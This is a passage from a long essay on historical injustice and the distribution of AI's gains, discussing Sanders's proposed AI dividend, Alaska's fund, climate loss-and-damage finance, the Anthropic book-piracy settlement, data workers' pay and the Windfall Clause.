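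One reason for national plans is that the United States can tax American companies but can't easily set up a worldwide fund. Yet the bill's argument that AI draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" also applies to people in other countries, who make up most of humanity and would receive no payments. The Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* notes that such a tax would help only the small share of the world's people who have a US passport. It also reports that the two law professors whose article Sanders relied on consider it an advantage that the tax would reach foreign investors. A Dutch pension fund with stock in an American AI company would have its holding diluted by half, and its pensioners would get no dividend.

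For luck egalitarians, a national boundary on payments is hard to justify, because citizenship is mostly an accident of birth and affects people's prospects more than almost anything else. The political theorist Joseph Carens, in a 1987 essay on open borders, called citizenship in rich democracies "the modern equivalent of feudal privilege". In *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), Ayelet Shachar compares it to inherited property and proposes that rich countries pay a levy on it. If Sanders's $350 billion a year were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. If it went only to the poorest, it would cover about 70 per cent of the cost of bringing everyone up to $3 a day.

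In the best-known reply, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that demanding standards of economic justice apply only among people who live under the same state, because it coerces them all and acts in their names. On this view, we owe strangers abroad help when they are in desperate need, but not equal shares. This could justify paying an American dividend before a global one, but not leaving people abroad in extreme poverty when relieving it would cost a fraction of the windfall. Nor does it explain why a state should be free to tax a Dutch pensioner's stock for the benefit of people richer than the pensioner.

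Rectification challenges the boundary for a different reason, which is that a country can owe compensation to people outside its borders. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, and a tribunal set up under an agreement between the two countries later awarded the islanders more than $2 billion, far more than the United States had provided to pay them. Under a citizens' dividend, a Marshallese woman whose home island is still unsafe would get nothing, while a Swedish banker who became an American citizen last month would get $1,000. Luck egalitarians and rectifiers would both pay the woman, though perhaps not the same amount.

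However, rectification can also justify limiting who receives the money. If a company made its money without wronging anyone, a follower of Nozick would say that neither Americans nor foreigners have a claim to it. And if the company had taken work only from American writers, it would owe only them.

Alaska's boundary is less arbitrary than it first looks. The Permanent Fund holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of Sanders's bill, or about $120,000 for each Alaskan. Shared among all Americans, it would come to about $260 each, and people in Mississippi need the money more than most Alaskans do. But anyone in Mississippi can move to Alaska and qualify on the same terms as people whose grandparents were born there. Brennan's opinion in *Zobel* depended on this freedom to move, which would mean little if each state could penalise new arrivals. A farmer in Malawi has no such right to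 move to the United States, so equal treatment of newcomers doesn't help him.

### Claims first, then equal shares

Alaska's history suggests a design for an AI fund in which the government first settles people's existing claims against it, and then everyone shares equally in what remains, including the people whose claims were settled. An Iñupiat family, for example, has land through its corporations and also gets the full dividend. This avoids the problem of making a single payment serve as both a repayment and a share.

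There is a good argument for this order in the case of a national fund. Company law generally stops directors from paying dividends that would leave the company unable to pay its creditors. A government that sends its citizens AI dividends while it owes money for land it took treats its creditors worse than a company could. Sanders's fund would belong to the United States, so it would be paying its owner's debts.

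Paying historical claims before an equal dividend needn't cost much. Alaska's settlement drew on a 2 per cent royalty, and 2 per cent of Sanders's yearly payout would be $7 billion, or about $20 from each person's dividend. That would cover the $2.6 billion Black Hills claim, calculated with compound interest, in under five months, though the tribes would probably refuse the money and Congress would have to return land instead. But William Darity and Kirsten Mullen have put the debt to Black Americans for slavery and segregation at more than $10 trillion, which would take over 1,400 years to pay at $7 billion a year. Paying claims first therefore works when they are small relative to the fund. If a claim is larger than the fund, paying it first leaves nothing for an equal dividend.

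Settling claims first also takes time. The Sioux have been in dispute with the United States since 1877, and New Zealand's settlements are unfinished after more than thirty years. If dividends had to wait until the last claim was settled, poor people would go without them for decades. A set-aside, a fixed part of the fund reserved for one class of claims, would avoid most of the delay. The government would hold back the 2 per cent, pay dividends from the rest at once, and release whatever was left of the reserve when the claims were settled.

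Claimants would also have to be careful about timing. In 1971 Alaska Natives knew there was oil, but its price more than tripled within three years, and their royalty was capped at $500 million. Claimants on an AI fund could avoid this by taking a share of its payouts, instead of a fixed sum, until the debt was paid.

Native claimants' bargaining power is the hardest part of Alaska's example to copy. Congress settled because their claims were holding up a pipeline that oil companies and the state badly wanted. A tribe that owns a good site for a data centre can refuse to lease it to an AI company, but no company has to settle the claims of Haiti or the Marshall Islands before it trains a model. If those claims are to come first, a legislature will have to write that into the law that creates the fund, before people start to count on the dividend and resist any cut to it.

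## Climate loss and damage: who pays for the past

The countries that climate change hurts most have no leverage like that of Alaska Natives, who could hold up a pipeline until Congress settled with them. For more than thirty years, these countries have argued at United Nations conferences that the countries that industrialised first, by burning coal and then oil, should pay for the harm. Negotiators call this harm "loss and damage", meaning effects of climate change that people did not prevent and could not adapt to, such as a drowned island or a wrecked town.

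On 26 August 2026 a mass of rock and ice broke off a Himalayan mountainside. The flood that followed killed more than 1,400 people in Nepal and China. *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (Arasu, 2026) reports that warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that held the rock in place. Nepal's government thinks it needs $4.7 billion to rebuild. "We did not create this crisis," the prime minister, Balendra Shah, told the UN in September. Nepal has emitted about 0.01 per cent of the carbon dioxide that people have released from fossil fuels.

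### Who emitted the carbon

Much of the carbon dioxide from a coal fire lit in 1900 is still warming the planet, so the usual measure of a country's responsibility is its total emissions over time. The table gives rounded shares based on the Global Carbon Project's records of emissions from fossil fuels and cement.

| | Share of emissions since 1750 | Share of emissions since 1990 | Share of world population |
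|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| European Union | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| China | 15% | 22% | 17% |
| Britain | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| India | 4% | 5% | 18% |
| Africa | 3% | 4% | 19% |

More than half of these emissions date from after 1990, so countries' shares depend heavily on the starting year. If the count begins in 1990, Britain's share halves and China overtakes the United States. Including forest clearance would raise the shares of Brazil and Indonesia.

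### Three rules for splitting a bill

Suppose a tannery poisoned a village well, and cleaning it will cost $30,000. The tanner has only $5,000. A shoemaker in the next valley, who knew nothing about the well, earned an extra $20,000 because the tannery's leather was cheap. A dentist who never dealt with either of them is rich.

Under the causer-pays rule, the tanner owes everything, but the village will collect only $5,000. Under the beneficiary-pays rule, the shoemaker owes up to $20,000, the amount he gained. Under the ability-to-pay rule, the dentist owes the money because she could easily cover the whole bill. A village that cared mostly about clean water might take $5,000 from the tanner, $20,000 from the shoemaker and the last $5,000 from the dentist. Several climate philosophers, including Simon Caney, combine the rules in roughly this way.

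Mostly the same countries would pay for climate change under each of the three rules, since the early industrialisers emitted a great deal, grew rich by it and can afford to pay. The rules give different results for Russia, which has emitted about 7 per cent of the total but is not especially rich, and for Singapore, which is rich but has emitted little.

The causer-pays rule also requires an estimate of how much of the harm the emissions caused. If scientists attributed half of Nepal's $4.7 billion to warming, a 24 per cent share would cost the United States about $560 million. The ability-to-pay rule requires no such estimate, so each country would owe the same amount even if the flood had been entirely natural.

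### "We did not know"

The usual defence of early emitters is that they could not have known their emissions would do harm, and we don't usually blame people for harm they could not foresee. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal would warm the earth, but he expected the warming to be slow and mostly pleasant. Governments had a clear scientific warning by 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report.

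Even if we fully accept ignorance as an excuse, it covers less than half of the emissions. Accepting it also shifts much of the bill from Europe and the United States to China, which produced most of its emissions when the harm was widely known.

Ignorance also doesn't remove every obligation. Someone who takes another person's umbrella from a café by honest mistake isn't a thief, but still has to give it back. If the atmosphere can safely absorb only so much carbon and everyone has a claim to a fair share of that capacity, early emitters were arguably in the same position, because they unknowingly used up other people's shares.

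The comparison isn't perfect, because the man still has the umbrella and nobody can hand back carbon burned in 1890. But much of what the carbon produced survives in railways, universities and bank balances, which is why many philosophers look at who holds the benefits instead of who was to blame.

### Owing without fault

Janna Thompson's argument that nations inherit their old debts also works for other lasting institutions, such as Georgetown University, which was supported by a sale of slaves in 1838. Butt (2024), in *Contemporary Rights and Duties of Apology for Historic Injustice*, also describes duties people have because of their connection to the remaining effects of past wrongs. Under the best-known idea of this kind, the beneficiary-pays principle, innocent people can owe compensation when they gain from someone else's wrong, even if they never asked for the gain.

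Butt has argued elsewhere that a person who condemns an injustice but insists on keeping what it brought him doesn't take his own condemnation seriously. Robert Goodin, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Christian Barry similarly hold that "innocent beneficiaries of wrongdoing should relinquish benefits which they wrongly received", as quoted in *Reparations* on the Blog of the APA. In a 2013 paper on the benefits of historical wrongdoing, Goodin argued that innocent holders may have to give these up even when nobody can find the rightful owners. That would suit a common fund well, because it separates the question of who should give up money from who should get it.

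This principle concerns benefits from wrongdoing, which makes it especially hard to apply to climate change. If the mill owners of 1890 did nothing wrong, their great-grandchildren have not gained from a wrong. A defender can reply that overusing a shared atmosphere was unjust even though the mill owners had an excuse, as with the umbrella. Someone who thinks an act is wrong only if the person could have known better will reject this reply, and will have to assign the costs of all emissions before 1990 by ability to pay.

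Nozick raised another objection, that you can't throw books into someone's house and then bill them for the books. But Nepal is asking for repair of a harm, not payment for a favour. The objection also works better against charging people who would gladly have gone without the benefit, and few Europeans would give up electricity.

Measuring the benefit is harder. Parfit's non-identity problem applies here too, since today's Britons would not exist without industrialisation and so cannot be compared with how they would have fared without it. Nepalis also benefit from vaccines and telephones that industrial countries invented, and Britain might argue that this should offset some of what it owes. Nepalis who lost their homes to flooding could reply that customers already pay for vaccines and telephones, while nobody has compensated them for the flood damage.

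Even people who accept the principle may doubt that a government is entitled to enforce it. In an essay for the Blog of the APA, Joel Ballivian imagines that a burglar leaves your neighbour without food. You ought to help, but that doesn't by itself entitle the government to make you pay. He answers that a state may tax people because it provides them with protection and opportunities, and may ask more of those to whom it has unfairly given more. This reply works for his subject, reparations within the United States. It does much less to justify an international charge, because no world government provides Swiss and Nepali citizens with services.

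### From liability to a voluntary fund

Governments recognised loss and damage as a separate subject in Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement. In exchange, the accompanying decision included a sentence, at the insistence of the United States, stating that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". In 2022, at a conference in Egypt, governments agreed to create a fund. The UN climate body's page about it, UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*, describes its purpose as assisting particularly vulnerable developing countries and does not mention debt or fault.

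The fund opened for pledges in Dubai in 2023 and attracted about $661 million, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). All contributions are voluntary, and the amounts follow none of the three rules. The United States, with 24 per cent of historical emissions, pledged $17.5 million and gave up its seat on the board in 2025. The United Arab Emirates, with about 0.3 per cent, pledged $100 million. If pledges had been proportional to historical emissions, the United States would have pledged about $197 million of the $822 million total reached by September 2026.

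Much of the pledged money has not arrived either. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu 2026), written for an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, cites World Bank accounts showing that about $325 million of the pledges was still unpaid by July, including $197 million for which donors had not signed agreements. The fund's board had set aside $342 million for the first round of projects, while countries had submitted 176 requests totaling $2.8 billion.

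Climate Funds Update notes that half of the original $250 million for this round was reserved for small island states and the least developed countries. A fund could set money aside for historical claims in the same way, but countries belong to these two groups because of their present circumstances. Barbados, for example, qualifies as a small island state regardless of its history as a British colony. The board has not yet agreed long-term rules for dividing the money.

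Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) explains that Nepal asked for $20 million because that was the most a country could request for one project. In October the board held its first emergency meeting and provisionally set the sum aside. Nepal still has to submit a proposal and get it approved. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) quotes the campaign's convenor, Harjeet Singh, as saying that rich countries kept insisting the decision must not set a precedent. Singh is a campaigner, but his account fits those countries' conduct in July, when they opposed the word "urging" in a sentence about new contributions and preferred "encouraging".

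The same argument continued at the climate conference in Antalya in November. Developing countries wanted the text to call on developed countries for new money. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that negotiators first replaced this call with encouragement for "continued efforts", then removed even the reference to adequate and predictable resources from the final version. By then the fund's board had not yet approved an ordinary request.

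### What the World Court said

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that is losing land to the sea, took the historical claim to court by persuading the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what states owe one another over the climate. On 23 July 2025 the judges answered unanimously that states have a duty, under general international law as well as the climate treaties, to take care not to significantly harm the climate system. A state that breaches this duty may have to stop the breach and make full reparation, including compensation.

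The opinion rejects two defences. The sentence from Paris concerns only Article 8, so it doesn't rule out claims under other law, and the general duty still binds the United States even though it has left the agreement. A state also can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that many others emitted too, since scientists can estimate each country's contribution.

But the opinion is advisory and orders nobody to pay. A claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between a particular state's wrongful conduct and its own loss, which Nepal would find difficult for losses from a collapsing mountain. The judges also did not set a date from which emissions became unlawful. The duty is to take care, and what counts as care depends partly on the science of the time, so states can probably still plead ignorance for the oldest emissions. The legal claim against Britain for its 1890 emissions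 is therefore still much weaker than the claim for its 2010 emissions.

### When fair shares change

Part of the claim based on past emissions may also lapse. The philosopher Santiago Truccone-Borgogno applies Waldron's supersession thesis to the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit without warming the planet beyond an agreed limit. He starts from equal shares for everyone, but argues that if industrialised countries have used up much of the budget and can't meet their basic needs without emitting more, they may become entitled to more than their original share, and poorer countries to less.

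Suppose two countries of equal size, North and South, could safely emit 100 units between them, so each had a fair claim to 50. North has already emitted 60. The remaining 40 would then all belong to South, which would still be 10 short of its fair share. But if North's people need 10 more units to heat their homes while they switch to clean energy, South may have to accept 30.

This seems right about the heating, since letting pensioners in North freeze would not help anyone in South. But the permission is narrow. It wouldn't cover holiday flights, and a rich country can often switch to clean heating sooner if it is willing to spend the money. The argument fits a poor country with old coal plants much better than a rich one like Switzerland. And on Waldron's later view, which leaves claims to compensation intact, North would still owe South for the 20 units South never got to use.

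### What AI companies have gained from the past

Under the causer-pays rule, the leading AI companies owe nothing for conquest, slavery or the coal age, because they did not exist then. Google was founded in 1998 and OpenAI in 2015. The rule can still apply to their home countries, and the United States could use some of its tax on AI profits to pay what it owes for past injustices, as it could with Sanders's fund. But the rule gives no reason to charge the companies more than other taxpayers.

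AI companies are emitting carbon now. A firm that powers a data centre with gas in 2026 can't claim ignorance of the harm, and it owes something for that carbon under the causer-pays rule. Complaints about how companies obtained their training data are also about present conduct.

Anyone claiming that AI companies benefited from past wrongs has to show that the wrong produced a gain, that the gain reached the company, and that the company didn't already pay for it. Claims about land fail the last test. In 1851 and 1852 federal officials signed 18 treaties with Californian tribes, which the Senate then rejected in secret, and the tribes lost the land anyway. Silicon Valley companies now own some of California's most expensive land, but they paid the market price for it. The gain went to earlier owners who got the land for almost nothing and sold it. Like someone who paid full price for a stolen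 bicycle, a company may have to give the land back, but it hasn't profited from the theft.

Universities are a better candidate. From 1862 Congress gave states land to pay for colleges. *Land-Grab Universities* (Lee and Ahtone, 2020) traced about 10.7 million acres of it, parcel by parcel, from the nearly 250 tribes it was taken from to 52 institutions. The grants were worth about half a billion dollars in today's money. The recipients included Cornell, MIT and the University of California, which have all trained many AI researchers. The records are unusually good, so the link between the taken land and the universities is well established.

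Working out how much of a company's profit came from the land is much harder. Suppose university research accounts for a fifth of a company's $100 billion profit, and money from the land accounts for a twentieth of that research. The share from the land would be 1 per cent, or $1 billion. Both fractions are guesses, and the company could argue for lower ones. University researchers also publish most of their work, so a Chinese AI company that never hired an American graduate has gained from the same land. If using that research creates a debt, the Chinese company owes the tribes too, and so do hospitals and farmers.

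Wealth from slavery has spread more widely still. Economists have compared British districts by how much wealth their residents had from slavery, and concluded that this wealth raised Britain's national income by about 3.5 per cent in the 1830s. That is good evidence that Britain gained, but nobody could trace this wealth through two centuries of investment to one company. The evidence supports claims on states, universities and old banks better than it supports claims on AI companies.

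Ability to pay needs only the companies' accounts, but it can't explain why the money should go to Haiti or the Sioux in particular.

### From a debt to a fund

Climate negotiators have now tried both compensation based on responsibility and funding based on need. A fund based on need can start before countries agree on blame, and it can pay for flood damage without proof that warming caused the flood. It can also accept money from countries that would never admit a debt. The United Arab Emirates, which had no reason to pay as a guilty party, pledged $100 million as a donor. So far, no country has obtained compensation for another's emissions by proving that it was owed.

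Donors can give less when they lose interest, but debtors still owe the full amount. Fill The Fund cites research that puts developing countries' economic losses at about $400 billion a year by 2030, and everything donors have pledged so far would cover about 18 hours of those losses. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that public pledges of climate money for developing countries fell by more than 70 per cent in 2026. Nepal had asked for "financial compensation", but instead it had to apply for money, subject to a limit and a board's approval. Treating the money as a donation also implies that the countries giving it have nothing to apologise for.

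The historical claim also did much to get the fund created. Governments of vulnerable countries argued for decades that the big emitters were responsible, and rich countries conceded the fund instead of accepting liability. If claimants stopped mentioning the debt, rich countries would face less pressure to keep making even voluntary contributions.

Payments can be mandatory even if nobody admits fault. Since the 1970s an international fund for oil spills has charged companies for each tonne of oil they receive by sea, whether or not their own cargo has ever spilled. A fund for AI's gains could similarly charge companies based on profit, which would avoid the loss and damage fund's worst weakness, its reliance on voluntary contributions. It could also leave claims for past harm intact. When several Pacific island states joined the Paris Agreement, they declared in writing that they were giving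 up no rights to compensation, and Vanuatu later led the campaign for the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change.

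## How AI is made: claims from knowledge, data and labour

AI companies did not exist when empires took land and enslaved people, but they train their systems on text and images that millions of people made, and they hire workers, many in poor countries, to label examples and check answers. Claims based on this work have an advantage over claims about older injustices, because most of the people involved are alive and some can prove what happened. The widest claim, though, reaches back to prehistory. It is that AI grew out of knowledge humanity built up together, so everyone should gain from it.

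### Five arguments for a universal claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the fullest defence of this view. They conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technologies that are both transformative and very valuable. A theoretical chance to benefit isn't enough, so a company would not meet the claim by offering a free AI model to a village without electricity.

One case for sharing advanced technology rests on five arguments. People have human rights to things like food, health care and schooling, and advanced technology is often the best available way to secure them. Developers who can do enormous good at a comparatively small sacrifice ought to do it. Birthplace largely determines how well people live, which is unfair, and sharing technology would reduce the unfairness. Every invention draws on knowledge that other people built up, so inventors should give something back.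 And the rules of the world economy are unjust, so people with the power to offset the harm should use it.

The human-rights argument no longer applies once everyone can meet their basic needs. The argument from shared knowledge still would, and it has the most to do with how companies make AI.

### The tree of knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the world's accumulated ideas, methods and data the global tree of knowledge. AI runs on binary logic that Gottfried Leibniz and George Boole worked out long before anyone could build an electronic computer. Scientists have a custom, which the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, that people who draw on common knowledge should add to it, usually by publishing. A company that can't safely publish a dangerous model could give back in other ways, such as providing useful services or paying for schools and health care.

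Nozick's objection to requiring people to contribute in return for benefits they never asked for applies here too. In another of his examples, neighbours set up a public-address system and take turns running it for a day. One man has sometimes opened his window and enjoyed the music, but Nozick thought he had no duty to give up a day when his turn came. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies do far more than this man did, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. He would be in a similar position if he had recorded the music and sold the recordings.

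That is a good answer to the charge that the companies are passive, but it is less clear that active use is enough to create a debt. An architect who learned geometry from Euclid and grew rich owes the Greeks nothing, and everyone else has as much geometry to use as before. If the architect owes anything, it is probably to teaching and research, which could mean paying for a school instead of sending money to everyone alive.

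Nozick was also asking whether the neighbours could force the man to take his turn. Someone can think that he ought to take it but that they may not make him. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use this distinction against the related objection that nobody chooses to be born into a world full of science. They say the doubts are mostly about force, and that people disagree much less about what fairness requires. Their argument therefore supports a voluntary pledge like the Windfall Clause more strongly than a compulsory levy like Sanders's. A government would need a further reason to compel payment, although governments already tax profits without showing that companies owe a debt to science.

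A second version of the argument concerns people who are contributing now. AI depends on people who mine rare earth minerals, teach, run transport systems, and fund research through their taxes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think all of them should get a fair return, and doubt that the wages and taxes companies already pay reward everyone fairly.

Critics of the claim can cite the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. If AI follows the same pattern, its makers will give back most of the value they create by selling it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that ordinary markets can satisfy the claim where prices don't exclude people. But cheap AI does little for the roughly two billion people without internet access.

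Some people, such as a fisherman on a remote island or a two-year-old, may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that if humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common, even the fisherman has a claim when a company uses those resources up. They also argue that because a great many people contributed to AI, but nobody can work out what each person contributed, the best way to compensate them all is to share the benefits with everyone.

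Paying everyone because nobody can trace individual contributions to AI resembles Nozick's suggestion of helping the worst-off group when nobody can trace past injustices. This is reasonable if paying a few non-contributors does little harm. It justifies giving everyone something, but it doesn't justify equal shares, because we can know that chip engineers contributed more than toddlers without knowing what any one person contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how much people should get and whether the shares should be equal.

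### Unjust rules and the missing history

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument about the world economy doesn't depend on how AI is made. Many philosophers think that a country's institutions must meet standards of justice because they organise cooperation, coerce people, and shape lives whether or not people agree. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy does the same through trade, treaties and sanctions, so it must meet those standards too. Someone who agrees with Nagel could answer that no world government makes the rules of the world economy in everyone's name.

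Philosophers also disagree about how demanding the standards should be. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the present system fails even the weaker standards, since 650 million people go hungry. They blame trade rules that favour rich countries and the difficulty of holding multinational companies liable for harm abroad.

How much anyone loses from these rules is hard to measure. Sahebi and Formosa cite an estimate that rich countries drained $242 trillion in resources and labour from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015. The estimate values poor countries' exports at rich countries' prices, so it can count a sale as a loss even if both sides gained.

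This argument concerns rules in force today, so it would no longer apply if governments reformed them, even if France still hadn't repaid Haiti. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list historical injustice separately, noting that access to technology might help rectify past wrongs, but don't develop the point. In Sahebi and Formosa's summary, the philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks people in rich countries are connected to the world's poor by a single economic order, by natural resources that the rich largely exploit, and by a shared history in which colonialism, genocide and slavery helped to cause present inequality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely heavily on the economic order and could develop their point by adding the history.

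Anyone basing a claim to AI's gains on that history would have to explain why AI companies should pay, when France still exists and still has Haiti's money. They would also have to explain why compensation should take the form of technology, since a people that lost its land may want the land back, and Haiti, which paid in francs, may want money.

The hardest step would be to show that history adds something to the other five arguments. The imaginary countries Pellar and Dorran are equally poor and have much the same claim under all five, although an empire plundered Pellar but not Dorran. A historical argument has to justify giving Pellar more and settle whether Riva, which the empire also plundered but which is now rich, should get anything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that past wrongs matter especially where they still affect a country's economic development. By that standard, Riva would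 get little or nothing, and Pellar's claim would be close to one based on present disadvantage.

### Seven million pirated books

Some authors can name the book an AI company copied and the website it came from, whereas nobody can trace a single teacher's contribution to AI. In 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

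So the authors were paid for piracy, not for their part in making Claude. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that bought a copy of each book and trained on it would have owed them nothing more. The case therefore doesn't help writers who believe AI companies owe them a share of the profits, though the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The authors also avoided the problem of the baseline, because they did not have to estimate how many copies they would have sold if Anthropic had behaved differently. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that was wilfully copied, without proof of loss. For the 482,460 works in the settlement, that range runs from about $360 million to $72 billion, so $1.5 billion is near the bottom. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) defends the sum, arguing that courts rarely award the maximum and that appeals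 could have delayed payment for years.

To qualify, a book needed a standard book number or Amazon's equivalent. It also needed a US copyright registration made within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million copies. Some were duplicates, but many books did not qualify because nobody had registered them in time. Foreign editions often had no US registration. Most contributors to anthologies also missed out, as did translators who had worked for a flat fee.

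Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* calls the book-number rule essentially unfair and calculates that rights holders claimed only about 7 per cent of the pirated works. The true proportion must be higher, because the total of seven million works includes duplicates, but the complaint about the rule is fair. A novelist in Lagos whose publisher never registered the book in Washington suffered the same piracy as a novelist in Boston whose publisher did. American law offers these fixed damages only for works registered in time, which explains the rule but does not make it fairer. Registration helped determine which authors could claim, much as treaties and ledgers do for older injustices.

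Lawyers asked for 12.5 per cent of the settlement ($187.5 million). After deducting that and other costs, Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimated a payment of $2,931 for each claimed work, before interest. Rights holders had claimed 91 per cent of the works, compared with around 10 per cent in a typical class action. Money for unclaimed works was shared among the claimed ones, so each new claim reduced the payment for the others. If claims had stopped at their mid-March level, the payment would have been about $4,876 per work.

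*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first instalment of $2,203.56 per work, about 70 per cent of the total, went out in late November. Bestsellers and forgotten monographs earn the same amount. Novelists usually split the payment equally with their publishers, while textbook authors have to divide theirs according to their contracts. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the textbook authors' association told the court in October that the process burdens authors more than publishers, who have greater resources.

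Most people harmed by AI do far worse. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 reported AI incidents. In about half, those responsible made some public statement, but only 15 per cent of the incidents led to any remedy, and 6 per cent of the records mentioned compensation. The records came mostly from public sources such as news reports, so they probably missed some private settlements. Even so, the writers were unusual in having a public register, a law that set damages in advance and a wealthy defendant.

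### What data workers could claim

Data workers write, label and rate the examples that companies use to train and test AI. Their claims are harder to judge than the authors' because data workers agreed to do the work, and their complaint is that companies pay too little for it. Only 4 of the 16 online work platforms that the Fairwork project rated in 2025 paid at least the local minimum wage.

Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, studied an attempt to do better by Tattle, an Indian civic-technology group. Chandhiramowuli spent eight months in 2024 working with Tattle, mostly online, and interviewed 12 of its staff and contributors. Tattle was building a list of more than 650 abusive slurs in Indian languages and a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts to test whether AI models respond safely on hate and sex-related crimes. It invited people who had faced such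 abuse or worked with its victims, including journalists, social workers and psychologists. They supplied examples and helped decide what counted as harm.

For the Hindi prompts, Tattle paid 23 contributors 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual Indian rate. When money was left over, it increased the pay for each workshop by about half. Most contributors were satisfied, partly because they cared about the cause, but one earlier contributor had turned the project down over the pay. Nobody found a formula for a fair rate. Tattle also learned that its bid had seemed expensive and that funders were unlikely to pay for larger datasets made this way.

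Tattle also considered charging social media companies for the slur list and sharing the income with contributors as royalties. Most interviewees left such decisions to Tattle and would let the companies have the data for free if that protected people, but one argued for tighter control. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues conclude that better datasets don't repair the original neglect, and that repair requires giving the people whom platforms harm a way to hold the platforms to account.

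The study covers one unusual organisation, and Chandhiramowuli helped it develop its principles on pay. Several contributors had professional jobs and didn't depend on the money. The harm Tattle wanted to repair was the neglect of online abuse in Indian languages, so the study doesn't show what a company owes a full-time worker it underpaid.

An example shows why that is hard to settle. Suppose a woman labelled images for 2,000 hours at 120 rupees an hour, about a tenth of Tattle's rate, when the legal minimum was 150. Her employer owes her 60,000 rupees (about $675) under the minimum wage. If Tattle's rate is the fair one, she was underpaid by 2.16 million rupees (about $24,300). Even with her hours and wages on record, the amount depends on which rate is used as the baseline, and only the minimum wage is legally binding.

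### Equal shares, larger shares or redress

| Claim | Who can make it | Who would pay | Amount | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Everyone | Companies that profit from AI | No formula | That AI draws on common knowledge |
| Pirated books | Owners of registered copyrights | Anthropic | About $3,000 a work | The download and a timely registration |
| Underpaid data work | The workers | Their employer, perhaps its client | Hours worked times the shortfall | Hours, wages and a fair rate |

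Only the shared-knowledge claim could justify paying everyone, and it was the most popular reason for sharing AI's benefits in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey. But if shares were based on contributions, most of the money would go to places that already have good universities. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors, including the inventors, may deserve more than others, and reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits.

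Suppose Riva has 10,000 scientists and Pellar has 100. A fund that paid countries for their contribution, measured by their number of scientists, would send Riva a hundred times as much as Pellar. People in Pellar could object that they have few scientists because an empire sent their great-grandparents to work in mines instead of to school. This is a good reason not to reward countries for their scientists, but people in Dorran, where drought kept children out of school, could make nearly the same objection.

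Any count of contributions would also favour people who were credited. In 1721 a Boston doctor began inoculating patients against smallpox at the urging of the minister Cotton Mather, who had learned of the practice from Onesimus, an African man he had enslaved. We know Onesimus's name because Mather wrote it down. Many other people contributed to medicine or farming but their names were never recorded, and nobody can now find their heirs. Equal shares give some people too much and others too little, but they are a reasonable compromise when the available measures would mostly reward wealth and record-keeping.

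Authors and data workers have a different kind of claim, because a particular company owes them money whether or not AI produces a windfall. If Claude had failed, Anthropic would still have owed the authors for the books. Authors and data workers can receive the money they are owed and an equal share of any later fund, as Iñupiat families in Alaska have both their settlement and the dividend.

Redress of this kind could be much wider than it has been. Paying $3,000 for each of the seven million copies, including duplicates, would cost $21 billion, which is fourteen times the settlement but less than 2 per cent of one year's windfall at the 1 per cent threshold. The company would have to pay this in addition to whatever it had promised to share, because counting it towards that promise would use money meant for everyone to settle the company's own debt.

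## The Windfall Clause: one fund divided by different rules

Suppose an AI company has paid every author and data worker it owes, and then earns more than any company in history. It might have promised in advance to share some of that money. The Windfall Clause (O'Keefe et al., 2020) is still the most detailed plan for such a promise. It sets out how much a firm would pay but leaves open who would receive the money, so we can use the same fund to compare how each view of historical injustice would divide it.

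### How much a firm would owe

The Clause works like an income tax, except that its brackets depend on the size of the world economy. Each year a firm calculates its profit as a percentage of gross world product and gives away a larger share of the profit in each higher bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration, and the last column applies them to a firm whose profit equals 2 per cent of gross world product.

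| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of this slice the firm gives away | What a firm earning 2% owes, as a share of gross world product |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Total | | 0.209% |

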